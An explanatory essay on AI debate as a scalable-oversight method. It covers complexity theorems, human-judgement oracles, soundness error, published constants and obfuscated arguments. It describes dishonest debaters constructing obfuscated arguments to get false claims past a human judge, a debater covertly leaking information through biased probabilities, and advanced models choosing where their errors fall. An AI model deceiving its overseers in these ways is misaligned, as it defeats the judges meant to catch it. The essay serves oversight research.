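# From Complexity Theorems to Risk Estimates: What Debate Theory Can Tell a Regulator or Developer

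## Debate, complexity classes and safety cases

AI debate is a proposed method for training AI systems on questions whose answers people cannot check unaided. Two AI systems argue about the answer in front of a human judge, who picks a winner, and training rewards the winner. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed the idea in *AI safety via debate*, along with a theorem from complexity theory, the branch of computer science that sorts problems by the time, memory and other resources needed to solve them. Theorists have since proved many more theorems about debate.

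Most of these results describe what happens as problems grow without limit. Someone deciding whether to release a particular AI system wants to know how likely that system is to fail, given the computing power and hours of human judging that went into it. Experts in the theory disagree about whether it can help estimate this. Some of the confusion arises because "efficient", "sound" and "asymptotic" have technical senses that are easy to mistake for the ordinary ones.

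### Debate as a training game

Two AI systems see a question and each states an answer, possibly the same one. They then take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit, and a human judge reads the exchange and decides which debater gave the most true and useful information. One debater's win is the other's loss, so neither gains by helping the other mislead the judge. Training repeats the game many times, and one model can play both sides, much as Go programs improve by playing copies of themselves. After training, a user can ask for the answer without running a debate.

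Irving and colleagues give the example of choosing a holiday. Alice proposes Alaska and Bob proposes Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice objects that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The debaters follow a single line of objection and reply until they reach a point the judge can settle alone, without listing everything that bears on the choice. If both play well, the outcome of that line is evidence about all the lines they did not take.

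The proposal depends on the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie in this game. If so, honesty may win at a Nash equilibrium, where neither player can gain by changing strategy alone. Irving and colleagues treated this as an empirical claim that might hold for some judges and questions but not others.

### What perfect play can decide

To get a theorem, they replaced the human judge with an algorithm H that runs in polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps it takes on a question n symbols long is at most some fixed power of n, such as n² or n⁵. They put no limit on the debaters' computing power. Then they asked which complexity class of problems the game can solve.

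A complexity class is a set of problems solvable within a given kind of resource limit. P contains the yes-or-no problems that an algorithm can solve in polynomial time. NP contains those for which an algorithm can check a proposed solution in polynomial time, whether or not it can find one. *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), a post on Lance Fortnow and Bill Gasarch's blog Computational Complexity, gives the example of finding 300 Facebook users who are all friends with each other. Nobody knows a method much faster than trying every group of 300, but checking one proposed group requires looking up only 44,850 pairs. PSPACE contains the problems that a machine can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes.

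Debate games with more moves correspond to higher classes in this hierarchy. In the table, ∃ means "there exists" and ∀ means "for all".

| Moves before the judge decides | Condition for a "yes" | Class |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | H(q) | P |
| 1 | ∃x H(q, x) | NP |
| 2 | ∃x ∀y H(q, x, y) | Σ₂P |
| polynomially many | ∃x₀ ∀x₁ ∃x₂ … H(q, x₀, x₁, x₂, …) | PSPACE |

In a two-move debate, Alice picks a statement x to make the judge say yes, then Bob picks a reply y to make the judge say no. Alice can force a win exactly when there is some x for which the judge says yes whatever y Bob picks, which is the condition in the table. Each further pair of moves adds another "there exists" and another "for all". By a textbook theorem, every problem in PSPACE can be written as a formula of this alternating form, with polynomially many moves and a polynomial-time H at the end. So for any problem in PSPACE there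 is a judge for whom perfectly played debate gives the right answer. Debate cannot solve problems outside PSPACE, because a machine with polynomial memory can find the winner by playing out every possible debate in turn, reusing the same memory.

Counting primes shows how the mechanism works. Suppose Alice claims that there are 26 primes up to 100, when there are 25. She has to say how many lie in each half of the range, and her two figures must add up to 26, so at least one of them is false. Bob picks a half with a false count, Alice splits it again, and after about seven rounds they disagree about a single number, which the judge tests for primality. The range of numbers up to 64 bits holds about 18 billion billion numbers, but the debate takes 64 rounds and the judge still tests only one number.

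The theorem limits only the judge's work, and Bob still has to know which half is false. The best exact counting method that Irving and colleagues cite takes roughly 2^(n/2) steps for n-bit numbers. At 200 bits that is about 10³⁰ steps, which would take a machine doing 10¹⁸ steps a second about 40,000 years.

Irving and colleagues called their complexity arguments "analogies only". They did not expect practical machine learning to reach all of PSPACE. They thought supervision would stop being the bottleneck once judges were above some threshold of ability, but left open whether people are above it. Real training gets close to optimal play at best, and they described their hope that debaters would still be honest under those conditions as "far from a solid argument".

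The notion of a complexity class also has limits. Even the step from judging alone to judging with one adviser adds power only if P and NP differ. Most theorists believe they do, but the question was still open in December 2026, as Computational Complexity noted. Class membership concerns infinite families of questions, while a deployed system will only ever face a finite list. Any finite list belongs to P trivially, because a program can store the answers.

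The error rates in the 2018 paper come from an experiment in which the judge was a neural network trained to recognize handwritten digits from a few bright pixels. Given six random pixels, the judge was right 59.4% of the time. When two debaters, one honest and one lying, revealed three pixels each, the honest one won on 88.9% of the images. With four pixels in total, the figures were 48.2% and 85.2%. Even with debaters that ran 10,000 simulated continuations per move, the liar still won the six-pixel game on about one image in nine. Most successful lies involved the digits 8 and 9, such as passing off a 5 as an 8. No one could have predicted the 88.9% or this clustering of errors from the PSPACE theorem.

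Barnes and Christiano later proposed cross-examination, in which a debater can question copies of its opponent that have not seen the earlier answers. As Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) recount in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, this extends debate to NEXP (problems whose solutions may be exponentially long and take exponential time to check). The paper itself aims to make the debate model more realistic. In slides on the work, Brown-Cohen and colleagues listed the challenges for the 2018 model: human judgement is noisy and expensive, real debaters have limited computing power, and an honest strategy ought to beat even a liar with unlimited power. They responded with doubly-efficient debate, in which the honest debater does little more work than solving the problem requires.

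### Human judgement as an oracle

Brown-Cohen and colleagues model human judgement as an oracle, a black box that takes a question of fixed length and returns yes or no in one step. This represents a person better than a polynomial-time algorithm would, since anyone can read an algorithm's code. A long task, such as checking a contract, becomes a set of instructions that call the oracle whenever a step needs human judgement. The oracle can also include search results or sensor readings. The debaters may consult it too, which represents what the models have learned about human judgement in training. Only the judge's queries represent asking actual people, so only those take human time.

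In this model, a correct answer is whatever the instructions would produce if human judgement supplied every answer they require. The theorems still hold if people, and therefore the oracle, are systematically wrong about something.

A result relativizes if it stays true whatever oracle all the parties can consult. *Affine Relativization* describes such a result as a statement whose truth does not change when the notion of a computer is broadened to include oracle access. The equation DEBATE = PSPACE relativizes because moves still match quantifiers when H consults a black box before it decides. The alignment team of the UK AI Security Institute, quoted in *How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026), holds that an interactive proof result must relativize to matter for AI safety.

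This requirement is demanding, because some of the best-known results about checking a powerful computer fail it. IP = PSPACE is the theorem that a single untrusted prover, answering a series of questions, can convince a polynomial-time verifier of any true statement in PSPACE. Under the PCP theorem, a solution to an NP problem can be encoded so that reading three random bits of the encoding gives a meaningful check. The standard proofs turn the computation into polynomials over a finite field (a number system with finitely many elements) and use the fact that two different polynomials of low degree agree at few points. Human judgement can't be turned into polynomials this way. A person can say whether a clause in a contract is ambiguous, but it is meaningless to "evaluate" that question at an arbitrary field element. Brown-Cohen and colleagues stress that both theorems are false once computations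 may consult a black box.

Chen and colleagues relay the intuition behind a more recent impossibility theorem by Barbara, Chiesa and Guan. In the example, a computation makes a million calls to a random oracle, and its output flips if any one answer flips. A lone prover can lie about one call, so the verifier must check essentially all of them to be sure of the output. If a rival prover knows the true answers, it can point to the false one, and the verifier can settle the dispute by checking only that call.

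Debate therefore depends on the rival. It assumes that one debater is truthful and that the two have equal abilities, which Chen and colleagues think may be unrealistic. Guan, Kalai and colleagues (2026) raise the same objection in *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding*, arguing that oversight matters most when nobody knows whether any of the models can be trusted.

### Completeness and soundness error

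When a judge's answers are noisy or a protocol makes random choices, a debate can go wrong by chance, so theorists describe its reliability with two probabilities. Completeness, c, is the lowest probability that an honest debater defending a true claim wins, whatever the opponent does. Soundness error, s, is the highest probability that a cheating debater gets a false claim accepted when the opponent plays the honest strategy. The definition that Brown-Cohen and colleagues use requires only that c be above one half and s below it.

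Repeating a protocol can turn a weak error bound into a strong one. The main theorem of Guan and colleagues has a soundness error of 1/3, while their experiment uses 2⁻⁴⁰, about one in a trillion. In their protocol an honest prover always succeeds, so a verifier could repeat it and reject at the first failure, and 26 independent runs would bring the error from 1/3 to below 2⁻⁴⁰. In a debate where the honest side can also lose by bad luck, the judge has to go by the majority of runs. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on averages of independent trials, then guarantees the same error level after about 500 runs. That is little work for a computer but may be a lot for a panel of human experts.

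The arithmetic also requires the runs to fail independently. Brown-Cohen and colleagues make this assumption when they model noisy judgement, treating each reply from the oracle as an independent random draw. But a judge who misunderstands a question in one run will probably misunderstand it in the other 499.

Soundness error differs from an error rate, usually written ε. For every false claim, even the most deceptive, the bound s limits the probability that the claim is accepted, where the randomness comes from the coin flips and the noise. An error rate is the fraction of a system's outputs that are wrong, averaged over a stated distribution of questions. A protocol with s = 2⁻⁴⁰ implies nothing about a trained system's error rate until someone shows that training produced a debater that plays the honest side.

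### Safety cases and the numbers they may need

The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body, uses "safety case" for an organised argument, backed by evidence, that a given AI system is safe in the specific setting where a developer trains or deploys it. The British defence ministry has a standard for such documents. For AI, the institute expects a safety case to combine mathematical and conceptual arguments for why a method works, experiments, the failure of a well-motivated "red team" to break the safeguards, and facts about the deployment and the company behind it. The institute does not think anyone can yet write a full safety case for models much more advanced than today's, so it has been producing partial sketches, including one about debate. Geoffrey Irving, first author of the 2018 debate paper, became the institute's chief scientist and is now, according to 80,000 Hours,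 chief scientist of Resolution, an alignment research organisation that he cofounded.

A safety case doesn't have to contain a probability, but if it depends on a system being right most of the time, somebody has to say how often the system is right and how often is enough. Suppose a system gives a million answers a year. An error rate of one in 1,000 means about 1,000 wrong answers, which may be acceptable if each does little damage and people can correct it. If a single wrong answer could be catastrophic, keeping the chance of any wrong answer in a year below 1% requires an error rate below about one in 100 million.

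Engineers call that eight nines of reliability, after the digits of 99.999999%. The notes to The Cognitive Revolution podcast interview *Situational Awareness in Government, with UK AISI Chief Scientist Geoffrey Irving* express pessimism about getting many nines from current safety techniques, and say these could all fail together for the same basic reason. If so, a developer cannot multiply the techniques' separate failure probabilities to get a small probability that they all fail. The institute is interested in complexity theory partly because it hopes for stronger guarantees.

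### Two meanings of "asymptotic"

In complexity theory, an asymptotic statement describes how a quantity grows. A quantity is O(n²) if there are constants C and n₀ such that it is at most C × n² for every n above n₀. The notation omits both constants, so it doesn't give a numerical limit at any particular n.

Take two invented algorithms. One needs 10¹² × n² steps, which is polynomial, and the other needs 2^(n/1000), which is exponential.

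| n | 10¹² × n² | 2^(n/1000) |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10¹⁸ | 2 |
| 10,000 | 10²⁰ | 1,024 |
| 50,000 | 2.5 × 10²¹ | 1.1 × 10¹⁵ |
| 100,000 | 10²² | 1.3 × 10³⁰ |

The exponential algorithm takes fewer steps until n reaches about 72,000. At that size both algorithms need about 5 × 10²¹ steps, or around 165,000 years at a billion steps a second. So the polynomial algorithm, though conventionally called "efficient", is slower at every input size where such a machine could finish either one in practice.

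A far more extreme case came from real research in October 2026, when AI models at Anthropic and OpenAI independently refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis. This was the conjecture that satisfiability, the problem of deciding whether a logical formula can be made true by some assignment of true and false to its variables, takes exponential time in the worst case. *The Exponential Time Hypothesis is False* (Cook, 2026) gives a short account. Anthropic's *A $2^{o(n)}$ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) presents an algorithm whose running time is 2 to a power that grows more slowly than n, with a proof in Lean, a language for computer-checked mathematics.

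Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, calculated from the parameters in OpenAI's paper that its algorithm simply tries every assignment on any input with fewer than 2^131071 variables and clauses. No computer could store an input of that size. Theorists call such procedures galactic algorithms. Recht (2026), in *Galactus the Devourer*, blames such algorithms on the habit of treating "polynomial" as a synonym for "good", which grew out of a 1965 paper by Jack Edmonds. Edmonds had warned against letting any rigid criterion get in the way of practical algorithms.

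Hidden constants are not always large, and those in the debate theorems may well be small. But someone has to go and find them.

UK AISI's alignment team uses "asymptotic" in a different sense. It defines an asymptotic guarantee as a proof that a process given enough resources (human data of sufficient quality, training time, network capacity) will produce a system with some specified property. In this sense, the training effort grows, and the open question is how much is enough. Neither sense implies the other. A proof that debate training leaves an error rate of at most 1,000/N after N games would be an asymptotic guarantee in the team's sense, even though it states every constant. An O(n²) bound on the judge's time has no bearing on whether training converges.

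The team chose this approach as a middle course because tests on current models may be too weak as evidence and full formal verification may be too hard. The team says it is still far from having such a safety case. One obstacle is obfuscated arguments, which are false arguments whose flaw neither debater can feasibly locate. If researchers overcome this obstacle, the team expects a guaranteed success rate of 1 − ε for some small ε. Standard learning theory treats the remaining failures as random draws from the data, but a sufficiently advanced model might choose where they occur, which would make a small ε much less reassuring.

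### From a class result to harm

Getting from a theorem like DEBATE = PSPACE to an estimate of harm involves six quantities, and each step from one to the next needs a further fact or assumption.

1. Class membership: which problems a limited judge can decide when the debaters play perfectly. This is a matter of growth rates and contains no number for any one system.
2. Judge queries: how much the judge has to look at or ask for a problem of a given size. *Debate is efficient with your time* (2026) links this closely to class membership, with a proof that debates needing O(log n) queries capture exactly PSPACE/poly, a slight extension of PSPACE. The bound behind the proof has its constant stated: the logarithm of the size of the judge's circuit, plus 3.
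3. Soundness error: how often a cheating debater gets a false claim past the judge when an honest opponent, or some other check, is in place.
4. Equilibrium error: how far trained debaters fall short of optimal play, measured by what either could still gain by changing strategy, and how many wrong answers get through as a result.
5. Deployment error: the fraction of wrong answers on the questions that users actually ask, which may differ from the training questions, and which a model may be able to tell apart from them.
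6. Harm: what the wrong answers lead to. This depends on who acts on them, whether anyone can undo the damage, and whether a small number of bad outputs is enough to cause it.

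## How many human judgements a debate needs

Human time is usually the scarcest resource in a debate, so of the six quantities, a developer will probably want to budget for judge queries first. *Debate is efficient with your time* counts these queries in the simplest setting, where the judge never makes a mistake and the debaters can compute anything.

### Reading 43 bits out of a trillion

The paper's measure, Debate Query Complexity (DQC), applies to any function f that takes n bits and returns 0 or 1. Two debaters see the input and take turns writing bits, one arguing that the output is 0 and the other that it is 1. The judge then reads some bits of the input and the transcript, choosing each based on those already read. DQC(f) is the smallest number of bits the judge can read under rules that let the truthful debater always win, whatever the other does. The transcript can be any length.

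Any circuit that computes f puts an upper limit on this number. A circuit here is a network of AND and OR gates with two inputs each, and its size is the number of gates. The bound is

DQC(f) ≤ log₂(size) + 3.

The proof is a short protocol in which Alice argues for 0 and Bob for 1.

1. Alice writes down the output of every gate in the circuit.
2. Bob points to a gate whose output doesn't follow from its two inputs. If Alice has written a 1 at the final gate, he can point there instead.
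3. The judge reads Bob's pointer, which takes log₂(size) bits, and then Alice's values for that gate and its two inputs, which takes 3 more.
4. If the gate is wrong, or if it is the final gate and shows a 1, Bob wins. Otherwise Alice wins.

When the true output is 0, Alice can write the correct values, leaving Bob no error to point out. When it is 1, any set of values ending in 0 contains an error, so Bob can find one in Alice's values.

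For a circuit of 2⁴⁰ gates, Alice writes about 1.1 trillion values, or 137 gigabytes at one bit each. The judge reads 43 bits, 40 of which specify where to look. In an alternative protocol from the same paper, the debaters move down through the circuit gate by gate and the judge reads the whole path, which is one bit longer than the circuit's depth. For a trillion-gate circuit a million layers deep, the judge would have to read about a million bits.

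The main theorem is that O(log n) queries capture exactly PSPACE/poly. Its proof applies the pointing trick to the judge. In any debate with a polynomial-time judge, Alice writes out every step of the judge's computation, Bob points to one faulty step, and a new judge checks only that step.

A judge who reads ℓ bits can reach at most 2^ℓ different positions across all possible answers. So deciding a function that depends on all n of its input bits requires reading at least log₂ n bits. If the judge may choose positions at random and err up to a third of the time, this minimum falls by at most three bits.

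For an input of n = 1 million bits, a debate needs at least log₂ n queries, or about 20. The upper bound depends on the circuit, and is 43 bits if it has n² gates and 63 if it has n³. *Debate is efficient with your time* concludes that such an input requires only around 20 queries, regardless of the complexity of the problem, but this leaves out the exponent of the polynomial, which multiplies the logarithm and is hidden by the O-notation. The omission does no harm here, since a judge can read 63 bits about as easily as 20. Theorists are unlikely to close the gap between the two bounds soon. A proof that some problem in NP needs log₂ n + 6 queries would also show that it needs circuits of at least 8n gates, and the best lower bound the paper cites is about 5n.

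The idealisations matter more than the constant. The judge is a deterministic procedure that never misreads anything, and everyone knows the circuit. The debaters are all-powerful, although in the gate-by-gate protocol they need only enough power to evaluate the circuit. For a general PSPACE problem, honest play could take exponential time. Reading a bit also differs from making a human judgement, such as whether a clause is fair, which no gate in a circuit computes. The paper leaves open how to handle human-judgement oracles and debaters with limited computing power, and whether debates between real language models show logarithmic scaling at all.

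### Limits on the debaters

Brown-Cohen and colleagues had built human judgement and limited debaters into their 2023 model, which made it less simple. They describe a debate protocol by three numbers, (P_time, V_time, q). The honest debaters run in time P_time, and the judge runs in time V_time and puts q questions to the human oracle. A dishonest debater has no time limit. In a doubly-efficient protocol, P_time is polynomial, V_time grows at most in proportion to the input and to the length of a question, and q grows more slowly than the input or, ideally, stays constant.

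Suppose first that every question has one fixed human answer. For a computation of T steps using an amount S of memory, the debaters can repeatedly halve the disputed part of the computation, as in the prime-counting example, with Alice giving a snapshot of the memory at each midpoint. After log₂ T rounds (20 for a million steps), a single step remains. The judge checks that step, consulting a person if it requires human judgement. The judge also has to check that each snapshot is well formed, so the judge's time grows with S.

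Cross-examination removes the dependence on memory. Alice writes out the whole computation, Bob points to one step, and the judge reads only what bears on that step. This is the gate protocol, except that some gates are questions to a human. In both protocols the O(1) human queries are at most one, and the honest side always wins.

The paper's motivating example is a long legal contract in which one misplaced comma could cost millions. With fixed answers, a person would only have to read the disputed passage, however long the contract. The debaters can also propose a solution, such as a research plan, and defend it step by step with about as many human judgements.

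All this applies only to arguments that a person could have checked in full, given enough time, which Brown-Cohen and colleagues call a key limitation. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) explains that doubly-efficient debate works with computationally bounded debaters but solves a more limited class of problems than the 2018 protocol. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras tried to widen the class again with prover-estimator debate, in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025).

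### When people give different answers

The paper's main theorem allows for disagreement between people. Its oracle now answers each question by asking a person picked at random, so each question has a probability of "yes" instead of a fixed answer. A set of instructions that relies on these answers can therefore return different verdicts on different runs. The correct answer is "yes" if the instructions return "yes" more than two thirds of the time, and "no" if they do so less than one third of the time.

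Bob now has to dispute a probability rather than point to a wrong answer, because an unusual answer may be due to chance. The protocol has one round for each step of the computation.

1. Alice states p̂, her figure for the probability that the step outputs 1, given what came before.
2. The debaters generate a random number between 0 and 1. Each side's contribution comes from a copy that hasn't seen the rest of the debate. They add the two contributions and drop any whole part. If either contribution is truly random, so is the sum, and neither side can rig it.
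3. If the number is at most p̂, the step outputs 1. Otherwise it outputs 0.
4. Bob either accepts p̂ or stops the debate and challenges it.
5. After a challenge, the judge puts the question to r people. If the fraction who say "yes" differs from p̂ by 1/(4d) or more, Bob wins, and otherwise Alice does. The numbers r and d depend on how sensitive the computation is.
6. If Bob never challenges, the output of the last step is the verdict.

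Brown-Cohen and colleagues illustrate this with a review of research on whether caffeine helps students learn. The instructions exclude studies with clear methodological flaws, which is a matter of judgement. Alice leaves out a study and claims that three quarters of people would say it has such a flaw. Bob challenges the claim. The judge polls human raters, and Alice wins if the share who see a flaw is close enough to 75%.

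The theorem (6.2 in the paper) guarantees completeness of 3/5 and a soundness error of 2/5. The table compares it with the results for fixed answers, where l is the length of a question.

| Human answers | Honest debater's time | Judge's time | Human queries | Honest side wins with probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed, memory S | O(T log T) | O(S log T) | at most 1 | 1 |
| Fixed, with cross-examination | O(T log T) | O(l log T) | at most 1 | 1 |
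| Variable, with cross-examination | O(K²T log T) | O(K² + l log T) | O(K²) | at least 3/5 |

### The Lipschitz constant K

K limits how far the verdict can move when human opinion moves a little. Write M for the instructions, O for the actual human oracle and O′ for any other oracle. M is K-Lipschitz at O if, for every input x,

|P[M with O says yes] − P[M with O′ says yes]| < K × (the largest change in the probability of "yes" on any one question).

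The theorem needs this condition because small errors add up. If Alice can misstate each of T probabilities by 1/T without Bob or the judge noticing, the combined error could reverse the verdict.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues contrast the mean of a population's answers to a yes-or-no question with their XOR, which records whether the number of "yes" answers is odd. Changing a few answers hardly moves the mean, but changing any single answer flips the XOR. If each of 1,000 people has a 1 in 1,000 chance of answering wrongly, the mean shifts by at most 0.001 on average, while the XOR is wrong 43% of the time. The researchers argue that a quantity as fragile as the XOR is hardly worth computing, since nobody could estimate the human probabilities precisely enough.

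Some worthwhile questions are nearly as fragile. For example, a contract of 1,000 clauses may be acceptable only if every clause is. If each clause's chance of approval falls from 100% to 99.9%, the chance that all 1,000 pass falls from 100% to 37%. For smaller shifts, the drop in the contract's chance approaches 1,000 times the drop in each clause's, so K is about 1,000. This is the comma case that motivated the work, in which one bad passage makes the whole document unacceptable.

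Whoever writes the instructions can lower K. Suppose 90% of readers agree on each clause, and the instructions say to decide each one by a majority vote of 51 readers. Opinion on a clause then has to shift by around 20 percentage points before the verdict is at much risk of changing, and K falls below 5. This doesn't help with clauses on which readers split evenly.

K must also be above 1/3 for any question that human judgement can decide either way. For such a question, a different pattern of human answers would turn a clear "yes" (above 2/3) into a clear "no" (below 1/3), so the probability of a "yes" verdict can move by more than 1/3 while no human probability moves by more than 1. Every computation of T steps has a K of order T at most, but that bound is too large to help because, according to the paper, the protocol saves human effort only when K grows more slowly than the square root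 of T.

### Putting in the published constants

Brown-Cohen and colleagues set d = 150K, rounded up, and r = 192 × d² × ln 100 in their protocol, but they do not calculate the totals. For K = 1, d is 150 and r is 192 × 22,500 × 4.605, or about 19.9 million.

So when Bob challenges a step that depends on human judgement, the judge has to collect about 20 million answers to a single question. At a minute each, that is roughly 330,000 hours, or 166 years of full-time work. In the caffeine example, Alice's 75% would have to match the poll to within 1/600, so the poll result would have to fall between about 74.8% and 75.2%. Far fewer than 20 million people are qualified to judge the methods of a clinical trial.

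The alternative is to follow the instructions directly and ask one person whenever they call for a judgement, which takes at most T human answers. With the published constants, the debate therefore saves human time only for computations with more than about 20 million steps that need human judgement. At K = 10 the threshold is 2 billion. For the contract with 51 readers per clause, taking K as 5, a single challenge would need about 500 million judgements, while putting every clause to its 51 readers would need 51,000.

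*Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments*, a post presenting the paper, calls the number of queries "constant", meaning that it doesn't grow with the length of the computation, so even twenty million queries would count as constant. In their conference slides, Brown-Cohen and colleagues said the earlier theory lacked "tight quantitative bounds" on the number of human queries. In the same slides, they summarised the new theorem as giving O(1) queries for any problem that a probabilistic algorithm can solve, without mentioning K.

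Brown-Cohen and colleagues also wrote in the slides that honesty requires "compute comparable to direct solution", which leaves out a large factor. To be sure of her figures, an honest Alice draws 192 × d² × ln(100T) simulated human answers at every step. With K = 1 and T = 20 million, that is about 92 million simulations per step and nearly 2 × 10¹⁵ in all. A language model might use far less compute by stating a probability directly, but the proof requires Alice's figure to be within 1/1,200 of the truth, and nothing guarantees that a model's stated probability would be that accurate.

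Two things make these numbers less daunting. First, the judge polls people only after a challenge to a step that involves human judgement, and a challenge to an accurate figure almost always loses, so two well-trained debaters might seldom trigger a poll. The judge must still be able to carry one out for the threat of a poll to influence the debaters. Second, people are needed only during training. When a user later asks the trained system a question, the debate runs without human judgements, and the user relies on Alice's answer unless Bob objects.

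### How much of the 20 million is slack

The constants come from a proof written to show that a bound exists, and much of their size is a matter of convenience. The soundness error adds up as follows:

1/3 + 1/150 + 1/25 + 1/50 = 2/5.

The first term is the chance that the instructions themselves produce "yes" when the answer is "no". The second, K/d, covers misstatements by Alice that are too small for Bob to challenge. The last two cover bad luck in sampling by Bob or the judge.

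The gap between 1/3 and 2/5 is 1/15, and the proof allots only a tenth of it to K/d. This requires many more human answers than necessary, because their number grows with the inverse square of K/d but only logarithmically as the sampling terms shrink. If K/d is 1/30 instead, so that d = 30K, and each chance of a sampling failure falls from 1/50 to 1/100, the soundness error is about 0.397, still below 2/5, and completeness stays above 3/5. The proof also uses a weak form of the Chernoff bound, a standard limit on how far a sample average strays from the truth. Hoeffding's inequality gives the same assurance with a sixth of the samples. Together these changes reduce r to 32 × 30² × ln 200, or about 153,000 for K = 1, without changing the structure of the proof.

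The debaters can also reduce the number of human answers needed. Their errors in estimating human opinion take up part of the tolerance, and they can reduce those errors with computing power instead of human time. If their estimates were exact, the judge could work with a margin of about 2.8 percentage points, and 3,300 answers would be enough.

| K | Published constants | Same proof, retuned | Exact debaters |
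|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 19.9 million | 153,000 | 3,300 |
| 10 | 2 billion | 15 million | 330,000 |
| 100 | 200 billion | 1.5 billion | 33 million |

The last two columns are calculated from the published argument, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues have not endorsed them. If the debaters are very good at predicting people, at least 99.9% of the 20 million judgements appear to be unnecessary. But every column still grows as K², because estimating a proportion to within a margin e takes a number of answers that grows as 1/e², and here e has to shrink in proportion to 1/K. Better constants won't change that for this protocol, although a different protocol might avoid it.

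There may also be reasons to keep the tolerance narrower than the verdict allows. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) studies a debater that wins honestly but biases its probabilities slightly to convey something else to the judge. Small biases don't change its chance of winning. The information leaked in one round grows with the square of the bias, and the total can grow in proportion to the number of rounds. A wider tolerance would reduce the number of human answers needed but leave more room for such leaks.

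### The version in Lean

The authors also wrote a version of the main theorem in Lean, so a computer has checked the proof. They say the constants in that version differ from those in the paper and advise, "if unsure, trust the formalized constants", so 20 million is not their preferred figure.

*Stochastic doubly-efficient debate formalization*, the project's README file, lists other differences. The Lean proof concentrates on correctness, measures time only by counting oracle queries, and leaves out memory. It defines the Lipschitz condition slightly differently, which makes the theorem a little stronger. The random number in each round comes from outside the debate, whereas in the article the debaters produce it together. The README gives no numerical value for r, so a developer who wanted the checked counterpart of the 20 million would have to work it out from the code, which has a separate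 file for each player's query count.

In *Formalizing a theoretical AI safety result*, Irving (2023) told the mathematician Kevin Buzzard that the two figures of 3/5 in the Lean theorem were probabilities of success, and that all that mattered was that they were above one half. (The Lean statement gives soundness as the honest side's chance of winning, so its 3/5 matches the article's error of 2/5.) Being above one half is enough for a complexity theorist, because repetition can turn any fixed advantage into near certainty, but a developer has to pay for the repetitions.

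### Driving the error down

A debate that gives the wrong verdict two times in five is of little use on its own. The paper's remedy is to repeat the debate and take the majority verdict. If each run is wrong with probability at most 2/5, Hoeffding's inequality bounds the chance of a wrong majority after m runs by exp(−2m × 0.1²). This bound falls below one in a million at m = 691.

If Bob challenged a human-judgement step in every run, the published constants would require 691 × 19.9 million answers, or about 13.7 billion, at K = 1. Following the instructions directly also needs repetition, but 249 runs are enough for the same reliability because each run is wrong at most one time in three. Debate would therefore need fewer human judgements only if a single direct run involved more than about 55 million.

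Repeating the whole debate wastes human judgements, though. The debaters could instead carry out the instructions many times within one debate and take the majority result as the verdict. Bob can still stop the debate only once, so there is at most one poll. With exact debaters and K = 1, about 1,045 internal runs and one poll of 4,400 people would bring the total error below one in a million. This variant is a sketch based on the published proof, and the paper doesn't discuss it. If it is correct, extra reliability requires mostly computing power, and the number of people polled grows only logarithmically as the error shrinks.

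None of this removes errors that the raters share, because the arithmetic still assumes independent answers. If 70% of them misread a clause in the same way, a larger poll only measures the 70% more precisely, and if Alice predicted that figure, she would win every repetition.

A reward model, a neural network trained to predict human ratings, could replace the raters and give 20 million answers cheaply, but its mistakes would recur across those answers. Brown-Cohen and colleagues expect the oracle to be flawed in practice for this reason, and they left open whether debate can work when the oracle is wrong about some questions.

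## Error rates when debaters have limited computing power

Doubly-efficient debate needs an argument that the honest debater can write out in full, in steps that people can judge. An AI system may know an answer through shortcuts that people don't share, and an explanation without those shortcuts may be too long for it to produce. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* considers recursion as a remedy. Suppose Alice's reasoning takes 1,000 steps, and explaining any one of them to a person takes another 1,000. Alice writes out her 1,000 steps, Bob points to a wrong one, Alice expands only that step, and Bob points to a wrong step in the expansion. Alice writes 2,000 steps instead of a million, and the judge checks only one.

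This works only if Bob can tell which step is wrong. If he knows only that one of the steps is wrong, he has to check them all, which saves him no work.

### Errors that neither debater can find

A simple test can show that a number isn't prime without revealing its factors. If N is an odd prime, 2^(N−1) leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by N. For N = 8,633 the remainder is 7,020, so 8,633 isn't prime, but the test doesn't produce its factors, 89 and 97. Computers can run a refined version of this test on numbers with hundreds of digits, but nobody knows an efficient way to factor numbers that large.

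Now suppose Alice claims that a 617-digit number is prime, when it is the product of two primes of similar length. She splits the possible factors up to the number's square root into two ranges and says that neither contains a factor. Both debaters can run a primality test, so both know that she is wrong about one range. But Bob doesn't have enough computing power to reliably pick that range. If he did, he could find the factor by repeating the choice about 1,000 times. If he guesses each time, he almost certainly ends up at a number that isn't a factor, and the judge rules for Alice.

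Barnes and Christiano used a similar factoring example in *Debate update* (2020) to illustrate obfuscated arguments. They doubted that factoring itself would cause trouble, because a judge could learn to distrust arguments about ranges of factors. Their concern came from debates between people on physics questions, such as one about a ball on a string. As far as they could tell, a dishonest debater could build an obfuscated argument for every question they had been studying.

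To build the argument, the debater picks a subclaim that is probably true if their answer is right and has about an even chance of being true if their answer is wrong. They argue that the subclaim supports the answer, then repeat the process with new subclaims. If the answer is wrong and the subclaims are independent, ten of them will all be true only about one time in 1,000. In that case the argument almost certainly contains an error, but the debater doesn't know where.

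Honest arguments can look much the same. Barnes and Christiano mapped out two that had about 30 and more than 20 steps and were still far from complete, and the judge often had to be at least 99% sure of a step to side with the honest debater. If 30 independent steps must all hold and the judge is 99% sure of each, the judge should be only 74% sure of the conclusion. One debater says the remaining doubt is harmless, and the other says there is an error somewhere. Whichever debater is right, nearly every step the judge checks will be correct.

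Barnes and Christiano concluded that debate can be trusted only where a random search through the argument would probably find a flaw if there was one. So the argument has to be small, or robust enough to be right unless many of its steps are wrong. Limiting the debaters to polynomial time shrinks the class of problems that debate with cross-examination can solve from NEXP to MA, the problems for which a randomised polynomial-time algorithm can check a proof by itself.

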